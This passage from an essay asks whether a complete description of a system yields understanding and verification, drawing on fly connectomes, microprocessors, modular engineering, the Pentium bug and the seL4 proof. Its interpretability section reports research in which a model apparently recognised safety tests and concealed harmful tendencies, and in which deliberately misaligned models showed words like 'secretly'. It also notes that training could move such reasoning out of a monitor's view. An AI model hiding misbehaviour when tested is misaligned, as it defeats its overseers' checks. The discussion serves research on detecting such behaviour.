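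These numbers are large, but they measure labour, which better tracing software has been reducing quickly. Nobody who worked on the fly map had to keep all 139,255 neurons in mind.

### What the fly map leaves out

Dorkenwald and colleagues tested their corrections by having people recheck 826 neurons. The two versions had an agreement score of 99.2% by volume. Coverage of the synapses was much lower. The software found about 130 million synapses, but it could attach the receiving side of only 44.7% to a corrected neuron. The rest were on tiny loose fragments, mostly from the thin twigs at the ends of branches. The map is much more reliable for strong connections, because a pair of neurons that share dozens of synapses still shows up as connected if half of them are missing. For most analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues counted two neurons as connected only if they shared at least five synapses.

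The images were also too coarse to show electrical synapses, where current passes directly between neurons, so the map has none. The map's label for the chemical each neuron releases is a statistical guess from the images. Dorkenwald and colleagues assumed that every neuron releases only one, although they knew of exceptions.

Sharper images would still leave other gaps. Jain and Lichtman point out that a wiring map doesn't show which receptors and ion channels a neuron has, though these determine how it responds to a signal. Substances such as dopamine can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly changing its wiring.

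The tissue blocks cut for the 2026 male fly wiring diagram didn't fit together perfectly. Michał Januszewski of Google said his team used a generative model, an AI system that produces images, to remove the seams before tracing. This makes practical sense, but the images near the seams partly show the model's predictions of the tissue there.

Nobody yet has a complete description of a fly's brain, then, if a complete description must be sufficient to rebuild the system. The map also describes only one fly. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared it with an earlier partial map of another female's brain and found that the strong connections were largely the same. But the number of synapses in a connection varied surprisingly, even between the two halves of one brain. In a region that flies need for learning, one fly had almost twice as many cells of the most common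 type as the other.

### What researchers have predicted from it

The fly map has still been useful for prediction. The New York Times' *After a decade, scientists unveil fly brain in stunning detail* reports that researchers built a computer simulation of the complete brain and gave it simulated tastes, and it produced the signals for sticking out the tongue. This is a success because nobody had programmed in the response. But biologists already knew this simple behaviour well, so the result doesn't show that the simulation would predict an unfamiliar one correctly.

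A second group, led by Janne Lappalainen, predicted the activity of neurons across the fly's visual system. They took the connections from wiring data but had no measurements of how strongly each neuron responds. They estimated those values by training the simulated network to detect motion, much as engineers train other networks. This worked well, which suggests that a partial description of a circuit and a good guess about its purpose can be more useful than a more detailed list of its parts.

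Most of the other results are leads for experiments. Researchers working on the June 2026 map found that local circuits near the relevant body parts control many of the fly's behaviours, with no central hub in the brain (Business News This Week, *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*). A team in Lisbon traced the taste circuits in the male fly. One member called the resulting diagram a "hypothesis-generation tool" that shows researchers which neurons to manipulate first (quoted in Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*).

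The next stage can take decades. Biologists have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't explain its behaviour as a whole. The original project aimed to connect the worm's genes, wiring and behaviour, and Jain and Lichtman write that this synthesis "has been elusive", even with only 300 neurons. A nervous system that small isn't too complex for a human brain to understand, so the complexity conundrum can't explain the delay.

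### Lichtman's doubt

Jeff Lichtman, who runs a brain-mapping laboratory at Harvard, doubts that a complete map would amount to understanding. Grigori Guitchounts, the neuroscientist who wrote the Nautilus essay mentioned earlier, asked him whether we will ever have a holistic understanding of the brain, and Lichtman said no. He compared the brain to New York City, which he said is hard to understand because too much happens there at once, not because data is lacking. He said that nobody reaches a ​moment when they suddenly get it. Lichtman proposed the more modest goal of describing the brain and using the description to form hypotheses.

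The first of his two reasons is that language is linear, with one idea leading to the next, so it is poorly suited to describing a million things that happen at once. This is plausible, but it concerns what one person can put into words. It applies equally to a city or a stock market, and people who will never fully understand New York can still find out whether its tap water is safe.

Lichtman gave his second reason after Guitchounts suggested that human brains may not be equipped to understand themselves. He replied that perhaps no machine can have an output more sophisticated than itself, and that our brains are only a little bigger than a dog's. His reply is close to Pugh's saying, and the blog Man Without Qualities connected the interview with Hayek's thesis. Like Pugh, Lichtman gave no argument for his claim. Von Neumann's self-copying machine at least shows that a machine can produce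 something as complicated as itself.

Lichtman also conceded that if someone built a network with the same wiring as a human brain, we would understand it no better than we understand deep learning. So he thought people might be able to build such a network without understanding it, which contradicts half of premise 3.

In the 2026 essay with Viren Jain, who leads Google's brain-mapping team, Lichtman redefined "understanding" instead of giving up on it. The two propose that researchers understand a circuit if they can simulate its activity, predict what happens when they silence neurons or cut connections, and generate realistic new wiring diagrams of the same kind. AI would do much of this work. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network already trained to predict how mouse neurons respond to new kinds of images.

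In *The limits of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries reaches a similar position with a more pessimistic argument. He argues that we could fully understand the brain only if there is a finite amount to know, we can physically access it, and we are able to understand it. Even if each condition had a 79% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be just under half. The 79% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. But he adds that doctors might not need complete understanding, because good predictions could be enough to repair a malfunctioning brain.

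Prediction is a sensible goal for medicine, but it is a flawed definition of understanding. An exact working copy of a system would pass the first two of Jain and Lichtman's tests perfectly without explaining anything.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the methods of neuroscience can explain a system that has been completely described. They chose the MOS 6502 chip because people already understand it, so they could check the answers. The chip dates from the 1970s and ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved its casing, photographed its surface through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. Their simulation of the chip could run the original games.

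Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They recorded every transistor while the games started up and analysed the data as if it came from a brain:

- **Wiring.** A program that sorts transistors by their connections found several "types". The chip really has only one type, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and global circuitry.
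- **Damage.** They disabled transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 none did. That leaves 385 transistors that mattered for some games but not others, so a careless researcher could announce the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor.
- **Tuning.** A few transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, as some neurons in the visual system do. None of the five they examined had anything directly to do with brightness.
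- **Rhythms.** The average activity of each region rose and fell in patterns that looked like brain waves. These were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence.** A statistical method for working out which regions affect which got some links right. It also missed an obvious one in Pitfall, from the accumulator (which holds the result of a calculation) to the registers (which hold other numbers the chip is using).
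- **Summary signals.** They boiled all the activity down to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, which is correct but says little about how it processes information.

Engineering students learn that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. The methods found real structure in the chip, but none of them produced this description.

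Jonas and Kording were cautious about extending this to brains, which evolved, are noisy and massively parallel, and have hundreds of types of neuron. They also admitted that starting up a game uses many functions at once. They might have learned more by disabling transistors while the chip repeated a single sum. They still considered the wiring diagram useful, because the simulation would have been impossible without it.

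Another objection to the damage experiment is that Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall mostly because of the program on the game cartridge, which isn't part of the chip. A neuroscientist might reasonably say the test was unfair because brains have no cartridge. I think this weakens the comparison with brains but not the main result, because the methods also failed to find the adders and registers, which are on the chip.

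Before this experiment, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) used his question to argue that neuroscience needs theories of mechanism. In Brown's retelling, an engineer understands how the radio works once she has traced its parts and drawn the circuit diagram. She can do this because she already knows what each part does and what radios are for. Jonas and Kording had the diagram, but their methods did not use that knowledge.

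### A model that anyone can copy

A language model is the clearest case of a complete description without an explanation. Its developer has a file with every weight and a short program that combines them. The file has no gaps or guesses, whereas the fly map has unattached neuron fragments and relies on predictions of which neurotransmitters the neurons release. Anyone with the file can copy the model exactly, record every activation, or change any single weight and run the model again on the same text. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can do this.

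So the developer can already pass Jain and Lichtman's first two tests, simulating the system and predicting the effects of damage, by running the copy. But the file consists of billions of numbers, with no labels showing where the model stores the capital of France or decides whether to refuse a request.

Interpretability researchers try to add the labels. Roughly, they want to know what the activations stand for and which steps lead from input to output, as an engineer would identify the adders and registers on a chip. Single activations are often hard to interpret because each contributes to many concepts, so researchers look for patterns across thousands of activations at once.

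In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced some of these steps. For example, when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a pattern for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin, which is good evidence that they had identified the pattern's role correctly. But they reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

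### Reading the words a model might say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went after a narrower target, the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of activations. At the last layer, a fixed table converts the list into a score for every word or piece of a word the model could produce next. In earlier layers the activations aren't yet in a form that the table can use, so Gurnee and colleagues built a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate them:

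1. Take the activations at some layer, *h*, and calculate how a tiny change in each would alter the activations at the last layer, *z*, both at that point in the text and later. In calculus this is the derivative ∂*z*/∂*h*.
2. Average the results over many positions in a thousand different texts. This gives one grid of numbers, *J*, for each layer.
3. To read the model's state on a new text, multiply its activations by *J* and apply the model's own table to the result. The output is a ranked list of words.

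The averaging measures a pattern's typical effect on the model's output, rather than its effect in a single sentence.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In safety tests it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the team removed those patterns, the model could show harmful tendencies it had otherwise concealed. Detecting this recognition helps a checker, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the test. The team also examined models deliberately trained to misbehave. In one that tended to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

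This last experiment follows Jonas and Kording's advice to test methods on systems where the right answer is known. It is still easier than real checking, because the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for.

The lens covers only part of the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists of words are mostly noise. The basic version finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and many important concepts need several. The lens can't read most of the patterns in the model. According to Anthropic's summary, when researchers stopped Claude from using the patterns the lens can read, it could still chat fluently and recall simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. A bad habit that needs no deliberate reasoning might therefore never show up in the lens.

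Outsiders have begun to examine the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the research. They say the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the report, but it also makes them less like independent referees.

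Gurnee and colleagues also found that training could change what the lens showed. They taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens even without an interruption, and the model behaved better. Removing the new patterns mostly undid the improvement, so in this case the words reflected something that affected the model's behavior. But a developer who trained a model until its lens looked clean couldn't assume that the unwanted reasoning was gone, since the training might have moved it somewhere the lens doesn't reach.

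### Why the file is not enough

Verification by inspection means examining a system's insides to establish that it meets a requirement, such as that a model never inserts a hidden flaw into the code it writes. A clear reading of "secretly" from inside the model at the wrong moment is good reason to suspect that it fails this requirement. But readings without such signs can't show that it passes, however many there are, because that would require knowing every mechanism in the model that could produce such a flaw and what triggers each one. Nobody knows this for current language models, so inspection can find some faults in them but can't yet rule faults out.

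Premise 3 makes verification depend on a complete description of human intelligence, but language models suggest that checkers instead lack an explanation connecting a machine's weights to the requirement it must meet. They can have a complete description of the machine, including every weight, and still be unable to verify it by inspection. Limits on self-description can't be what prevents them from finding an explanation, since Jonas and Kording's methods also struggled to explain a chip with 3,510 transistors.

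## The microprocessor and the division of labour

The engineers who designed the chip in Jonas and Kording's experiment could explain it because they had divided it into parts with known functions before they built it. Engineers today use the same method on chips that no single person could describe in full. This division of labour is the main reply to the self-knowledge limits argument. One brain may be too small to hold a complete description of a complicated system, but each person can know one part and rely on others for the rest. If people can produce a modern processor this way, perhaps they can also produce and check a machine with human-level intelligence.

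The chip in that experiment had 3,510 transistors. Ken Shirriff's *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) gives 1.2 million for Intel's 486 (1989) and 3.1 million for its Pentium (1993). *Tock, Tock, Tock, Zen* estimates that a single core of AMD's Zen 4 (2022) has more than 520 million (a core is one of several processors on a chip). Nvidia's Rubin, a chip for training and running AI models, has 336 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), and a full rack of Rubin equipment has 220 trillion. Looking at every transistor in one Rubin chip, at one per second, would take more than 10,000 years.

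Design teams have grown too. About ten people designed the 3,510-transistor chip, while Intel's 1995 Pentium Pro took several hundred. Mike Clark, the lead architect of AMD's Zen processors, told AnandTech that work on the first one began in 2012 and took five years to reach production, with contributors "from all parts of the company". He still had the slides of the original high-level design. He said "the bones are still there" in the finished processor, but that it looked very different.

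### From switches to software

Suppose a programmer writes `total = a + b`. Several groups of people, most of whom will never meet, have made that line work:

1. Process engineers work out how to print billions of transistors on silicon.
2. Circuit designers join transistors into gates, which combine ones and zeros. A NAND gate, for example, uses four transistors and outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 1.
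3. Logic designers join gates into functional blocks. Nine NAND gates can add two binary digits and a carry from the previous column. A row of 64 such groups, with 2,304 transistors in all, can add two 64-digit binary numbers. (Real processors use faster arrangements.)
4. Architects decide how the adder, the memory and the other blocks will carry out the instruction set, the list of commands that the processor accepts. One of these commands is to add two numbers.
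5. Language developers write the software that translates `a + b` into those commands.

| Who | What they must know | What they can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | How silicon, light and chemicals behave at tiny scales | What any circuit on the chip is for |
| Circuit designers | How fast a transistor switches and how much power it uses | How the factory prints it |
| Logic designers | What each gate outputs and how long it takes | The transistors inside the gate |
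| Architects | What each block does and how many steps it takes | The gates inside the block |
| Language developers | What each command does | Which blocks carry it out |
| Application programmers | What `+` means in their language | The processor |

Each of these products is a module, a part of a system that others can use by knowing its interface, without knowing how it works inside. The adder's interface specifies what inputs it takes, what it outputs and how quickly. Engineers can change the inside of a module as long as they keep to the interface. When Intel replaced the 486's method of division with a faster one in the Pentium, people could keep using their old programs because the command for dividing stayed the same.

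The separation is never perfect. Programmers who need the highest speed have to learn how the processor's memory works. Nvidia designed Rubin and five other chips together, which Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) calls "extreme" co-design. This approach trades some of the teams' independence for performance.

### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon (1962) used a parable to explain why it helps to build in parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally good watches of 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts down an unfinished one to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable assemblies of ten parts. He joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and ten larger assemblies into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current assembly.

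Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Simon compared them as follows:

1. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus has to complete only one.
2. An interruption costs Tempus the work of adding about 100 parts, on average, and costs Hora about five, so Tempus loses 20 times as much.
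3. Tempus adds 1,000 parts without an interruption with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora adds ten with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 9 in 10. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives about 3,600, and Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora. This estimate is roughly double the correct figure, because Hora completes most of his assemblies, and each completed assembly requires adding ten parts, not five. Counting the parts lost to interruptions, a watchmaker has to add an average of (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 parts to complete an assembly of *n* parts. Tempus therefore adds about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of about 2,000. Working without sleep at one part a minute, Hora would finish a watch in about 20 hours and Tempus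 in more than four years.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 1,000, Tempus needs only about one and a half times as long as Hora. A design team's interruptions are mistakes and changes of plan, and a project with millions of parts will certainly have some.

Simon's example of a safe is closer to the problem of checking. If a safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings, a burglar would have to try about 50 billion billion combinations on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set them one at a time and needs about 500 tries. Engineers who can test each module separately have a similar advantage over engineers who can test only the finished product.

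### Near-decomposability

Building in parts helps only if the parts don't affect one another too much. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with the interactions inside them. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on something like an average of their behaviour.

His example is a well-insulated building. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will even out within hours, while differences between rooms will take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature changes.

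The same property lets an architect ignore the 2,304 transistors in a simple adder. They affect one another constantly, but they affect the rest of the chip mainly through the sum they produce and how long they take to produce it.

Simon also pointed out that such systems are usually made of many copies of a few kinds of parts, which makes them easier to describe. Much of a processor's memory is one small circuit repeated millions of times. Rubin's designers therefore had to make far fewer decisions than its 336 billion transistors suggest.

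Only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. Simon thought they were common in nature because, like Hora's watches, they can develop from stable parts. But he allowed that they might only seem common, because any important complex systems that don't divide this way may largely "escape our observation and our understanding".

### Hiding decisions

A team also has to choose where to divide its product. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, such as book titles, and lists every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the end. For example, "History of Rome" also appears as "of Rome History" and "Rome History of". The program then sorts the list so that a reader can look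 up a title by any of its words.

Most programmers would make a separate module for each step: reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting the results and printing them. But all these modules would read the same tables in the computer's memory, so if someone later changed how the characters were stored, every module would have to change.

Parnas proposed instead that one module store the lines and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five. Only the programmer of that module needs to know how it stores the text, so a change to the storage affects nothing else. His rule was that each module should hide a design decision from all the others, and that its interface should reveal as little as possible. He admitted that his own specification broke this rule by fixing the order in which one module would list the shifted lines, which unnecessarily ruled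 out some good designs.

Parnas also noted that the two versions could be identical once assembled into a running program. The modules exist in the documents that people use to write, change and understand the program, and they may leave no trace in the running program. A checker who receives only the finished product may therefore have to work without the divisions that made it understandable to its makers.

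Good interfaces also reduce how much people have to talk. Fred Brooks, who managed development of a large operating system at IBM, noted in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to coordinate. Ten people make 45 pairs, and 1,000 people make 499,500. The 1,000 people could instead organise themselves like one of Hora's watches, in teams of ten that each send one person to a group of ten, which in turn sends one person to a top group of ten. There would then be 111 groups with 45 pairs each, or 4,995 pairs in all, a hundredth as many. The other pairs would never need to talk, provided that the interfaces cover everything one team needs to know about another's work.

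### What a team can know

If most of the designers never speak to each other, it is not obvious that anyone knows the finished chip will work. The philosopher John Hardwig raised the same question about science in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His main example was a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The equipment took about 50 person-years of work, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then analysed millions of photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Hardwig noted that many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

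Hardwig described the structure of such knowledge as a chain:

1. A knows *m*, and B knows *n*.
2. C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true, so is *o*.
3. D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that if *n* and *o* are both true, so is *p*.
4. E knows that D knows *p*.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig thought we must either accept that D and E know *p* without having the evidence for it, or say that only the group knows it. On the second view, D may say "We know that *p*" but not "I know that *p*". He was reluctant to conclude that nobody knows it, since that would mean much of modern science isn't knowledge.

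Hardwig's puzzle depends on his claim that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for what A says. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this "no-evidence thesis" and argues that doing so avoids Hardwig's paradoxes while keeping his point that experts depend on one another. Almassi seems right. If an engineer has a long record of correct reports about adders, her report that this adder works is evidence that it does, though a different kind of evidence from a test of the circuit.

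On either view, a team can know that a chip works even if no member could explain all of it. This answers the version of the argument that rests on the size of one brain. But Hardwig also insisted that a chain of trust must end with people who have the evidence themselves. C and D must also be right about how other people's results fit together.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994, a mistake of this kind cost Intel $475 million. The Pentium's new division method allowed negative digits, so the chip could estimate each digit of an answer and correct a small error at the next step. For example, someone dividing 87 by 3 this way might estimate the tens digit as 3. Three times 30 is 90, which is 3 too many, so the next digit is −1, and the answer is 30 − 1 = 29.

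The Pentium did this in binary, choosing each digit from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It looked up the choice in a table of 2,048 entries, using the first few binary digits of the divisor and the remainder so far. The method can recover from a slightly wrong guess, but not from a 0 where the table should have 2. Five entries that the chip could reach had this error.

Shirriff traced the error to the interface between the table and the circuit that supplied the remainder. To save time, that circuit held the remainder as two numbers still to be added. For the lookup, it added only their leading digits, which could make the result one step too low. (Adding only the whole-number parts of 2.6 and 1.7 gives 3, although the sum is 4.3.) The table therefore had to be right for both the correct position and the one below it. Intel had to lower some of the boundaries between the table's regions and leave others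 alone, and it lowered one that it should have left.

Published papers on the method described the effect, so the knowledge needed to avoid this was available. Whoever drew up the table either lacked that knowledge or misapplied it. In Hardwig's terms, A's fact about the adder was true, but C drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Only about one in 9 billion random divisions went wrong. Intel's own testers noticed the problem in May 1994, a year after the chip went on sale. The company considered it trivial and quietly corrected later chips. In October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician, found that three Pentium computers gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while his older computers gave the right one. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed magazines and colleagues, and the story reached CNN in November. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers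 who could show that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip.

How much the error mattered is debatable. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet it once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated once every few days. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel, and knows of nobody but Nicely who noticed the bug in actual use.

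Accounts of the cause also differ. Intel said that a script had left out five entries when it copied the table. Shirriff examined the transistors under a microscope and found 16 entries missing, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a misplaced boundary better than a copying error. Robert Colwell, the architect of the Pentium Pro, wrote that engineers had shrunk a table from the 486 and relied on a faulty proof that this was safe. But the 486 had no such table, and Shirriff suspects that Colwell, who worked in a different state, heard the story second-hand. So Colwell, though a senior architect at Intel, apparently didn't know how a colleague's module had failed.

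The bug shows that a division of labour can fail even when every module would look reasonable to the people working on it. But people outside Intel found and explained the error without a complete description of the chip. Nicely compared the chip with other computers. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, worked out the Pentium's method of division from a list of its wrong answers and built a simulation that made the same mistakes.

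### Does intelligence divide into modules?

A processor divides neatly into parts because people designed it that way, but intelligence may not be divisible like this. Schierwagen (2018) argues in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* that brains do not separate into nearly independent parts, so any attempt to understand and copy them piece by piece "must necessarily fail".

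Schierwagen mainly criticises the theory that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of many copies of one small circuit, arranged in columns. Researchers on projects such as Blue Brain hoped to work out what one column computes and then assemble a simulated brain from copies. Schierwagen reports that the number and types of neurons in a column vary, that some species have no such columns, and that nobody has found the basic computation. A single mental function can involve many regions, and one region can serve several functions. He adds that many different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour, so observers can't infer how a brain is organised from what it does.

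He bases his general conclusion on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that truly complex systems lose their essential nature when taken apart and that no computer model can fully capture them.

The evidence about columns is a good reason to doubt that researchers have found the brain's modules, but it doesn't show that the brain has none. Schierwagen asserts, but doesn't show, that the brain belongs in Rosen's class of complex systems. Like Hayek's claim that the mind is a whole, this depends on how strongly the parts interact, which researchers would have to measure. Some strokes leave people unable to recognise faces but still able to read and talk, so the brain's parts are at least partly independent. It is also sometimes possible to work back from behaviour to mechanism. Coe did this with the Pentium because he already knew how engineers usually build dividers,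 although a divider is far simpler than a brain.

Engineers can build trained networks without first finding the brain's modules, so Schierwagen's objection applies more strongly to checking machines than to building them. If intelligence resists division wherever it occurs, a machine with human-level intelligence will resist it too, and checkers won't be able to share the work as chip designers do.

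### A team has limits too

Another objection is that a team is still finite, so adding people only moves the limit. But a design team can move it again by recruiting more people and buying more disks when its product gets bigger. Charlesworth's theorem does give every group a blind spot about a program that simulates the group, though it doesn't prevent a team from describing its product.

Brooks's count shows that this growth has a downside, and past some point a larger team may get less done. How soon that happens depends on how well the product can be divided, so this objection partly depends on Schierwagen's.

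Everyone on a large team can also learn the same wrong rule, and adding colleagues with the same training won't expose the mistake. Outsiders with different methods may help more, as they did with the Pentium, and they don't need to understand the team or themselves to do so.

### Who designs the weights?

The most serious objection is that AI developers divide up the work of building a network, but not the network itself. One team prepares the training data, another writes the training program, and others build the chips, run the computers and test the results. They can apply Parnas's rule to all of this work. But training sets the weights, and no engineer decides which part of the network will do which job or what it will hide from the rest. There are no design documents for these parts, and researchers have so far traced only some of a network's steps, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

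This isn't a problem for building AI, since the training apparatus produces the weights. But the reply helps much less with verification, because a team may understand every part of that apparatus and still know little about the weights it produces.

The best available answer is to treat the whole network as one module and restrict its interface. Suppose a hospital uses a trained network to suggest doses of a drug. A programmer can add a few lines of ordinary code that reject any dose above a fixed maximum. As long as every suggestion has to pass through that code, people can verify that no higher dose gets through, whatever the network's weights are. They don't need to understand the network to do this.

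Restricting a system's interface works only for requirements that a simple program can enforce. Hospital code that enforces a maximum dose can't tell whether a lower dose is right for a particular patient. A general assistant that writes software, sends messages and gives advice has a much wider interface, and nobody can write a short rule that separates its good advice from its bad. The more a system's usefulness depends on general intelligence, the less a checker can achieve by restricting its interface.

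### When AI writes the code

The reply also depends on the members of the team being people, which is becoming less true. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't measure Claude's share of the decisions, since a person may have chosen what to build and how to divide the work.

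Engineers have delegated design work to programs for decades. Intel used one called Espresso to fit the Pentium's 2,048-entry table into 112 rows of circuitry. Finding the most compact layout is generally too hard even for a computer, so Espresso used rules of thumb to find a good one. No one had to choose where each transistor went, but anyone could have checked the layout by trying all 2,048 inputs and comparing the results with the table. If Shirriff is right about the cause of the bug, the faulty chip would have passed this check because the table was wrong.

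Code from a language model is harder to check this way, because engineers often don't have a table of correct answers to compare it with. They usually have a short request in English and some tests. But people can read code, unlike weights. If an engineer reads what Claude has written and can explain it, the humans on the team understand that module as well as if a colleague had written it.

At 80%, Claude writes four lines for every line from another source, so engineers who used to spend most of their time writing code would have to spend much more of it reading. They may be tempted to run the tests and skip the reading, or to have another AI system do the review. Hardwig's chain could then end with an AI system instead of a person who has the evidence. A good track record would give the engineers some reason to trust that system, but they couldn't safely rely on its own account of its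 performance, because models are poor at predicting their own success and behaviour.

Human teams already have modules that nobody understands, usually because the person who wrote them has left. Such gaps can be harmless if the interface is sound, and someone can fill them by reading the code. If they become normal, the humans will no longer jointly understand the product. They might still know that each part passed its tests, but a faulty part can pass too, as the Pentium's division table did before the chip went on sale.

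## The seL4 kernel and proof against a specification

A proof can cover every situation a system can meet, while tests cover only some and can miss a fault, as they did with the Pentium. The best-known example in software is the proof of seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the part that has full control of the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so a fault in it can affect everything else on the computer.

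In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires, and a computer checked every step. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) believed this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. They kept the kernel small by leaving files, networking and most other services to ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C code, while Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines.

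### What the specification requires

The team wrote the specification in formal logic. It defines the result of every request a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel should produce that result.

For example, the kernel must repeatedly choose which thread (a running program, or part of one) the processor should work on next. The specification requires only that the kernel switch to either a thread that is ready to run or the idle thread, which does nothing. A second, more detailed specification requires the kernel to choose by priority and let threads of equal priority take turns. The C code does this with a list of threads for each priority.

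A kernel that always switched to the idle thread, and so never ran any user's program, would satisfy the short rule. The detailed specification rules out such a kernel, but the example shows how easily a system can meet a requirement and still be useless.

### From the specification to the code

The team used a method called refinement, which shows that the code never does anything the specification forbids. For a simplified scheduler, it works like this:

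1. Define what it means for the code and the specification to match. The specification has a set of ready threads and the code has lists, so they match if the lists contain exactly the threads in the set.
2. Suppose they match at some moment, and the code then takes a step, such as running the first thread on the highest-priority list.
3. Prove that the specification allows a step with the same result (here, choosing that thread from the set), and that the two still match afterwards.
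4. Do this for every kind of step the code can take. If the two match at the start, they will always match.

The proof also covers every program that might run on the kernel, including malicious ones, because it assumes programs can do anything the hardware allows.

Most of the work went into invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. For example, if one item in a doubly linked list points forward to a second, the second must point back to the first. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which meant showing that no kernel operation could break any of them. Heiser, who was on the team, notes that the kernel doesn't divide into modules as neatly as a chip does because its functions depend heavily on one another.

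The proof can be divided by function, so nobody had to hold the whole argument in mind. Someone working on one function can rely on an invariant without knowing why it holds, because a colleague has to prove it before the whole proof is complete. Isabelle, the program the team used, lets people mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry". According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, so nobody had to take a colleague's word for any part of the proof.

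| | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 lines of logic | 4 person-months |
| Prototype, which a program translated into the detailed specification | 5,700 lines of code | about 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | about 2 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |

About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code, with roughly 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines as the team has covered more properties and types of processor.

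Early uses of the kernel, including student projects, had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification.

Heiser reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's length. A specification ten times as long would take about 100 times the work, or 1,100 person-years compared with the 11 the team spent on seL4.

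### What the proof assumes

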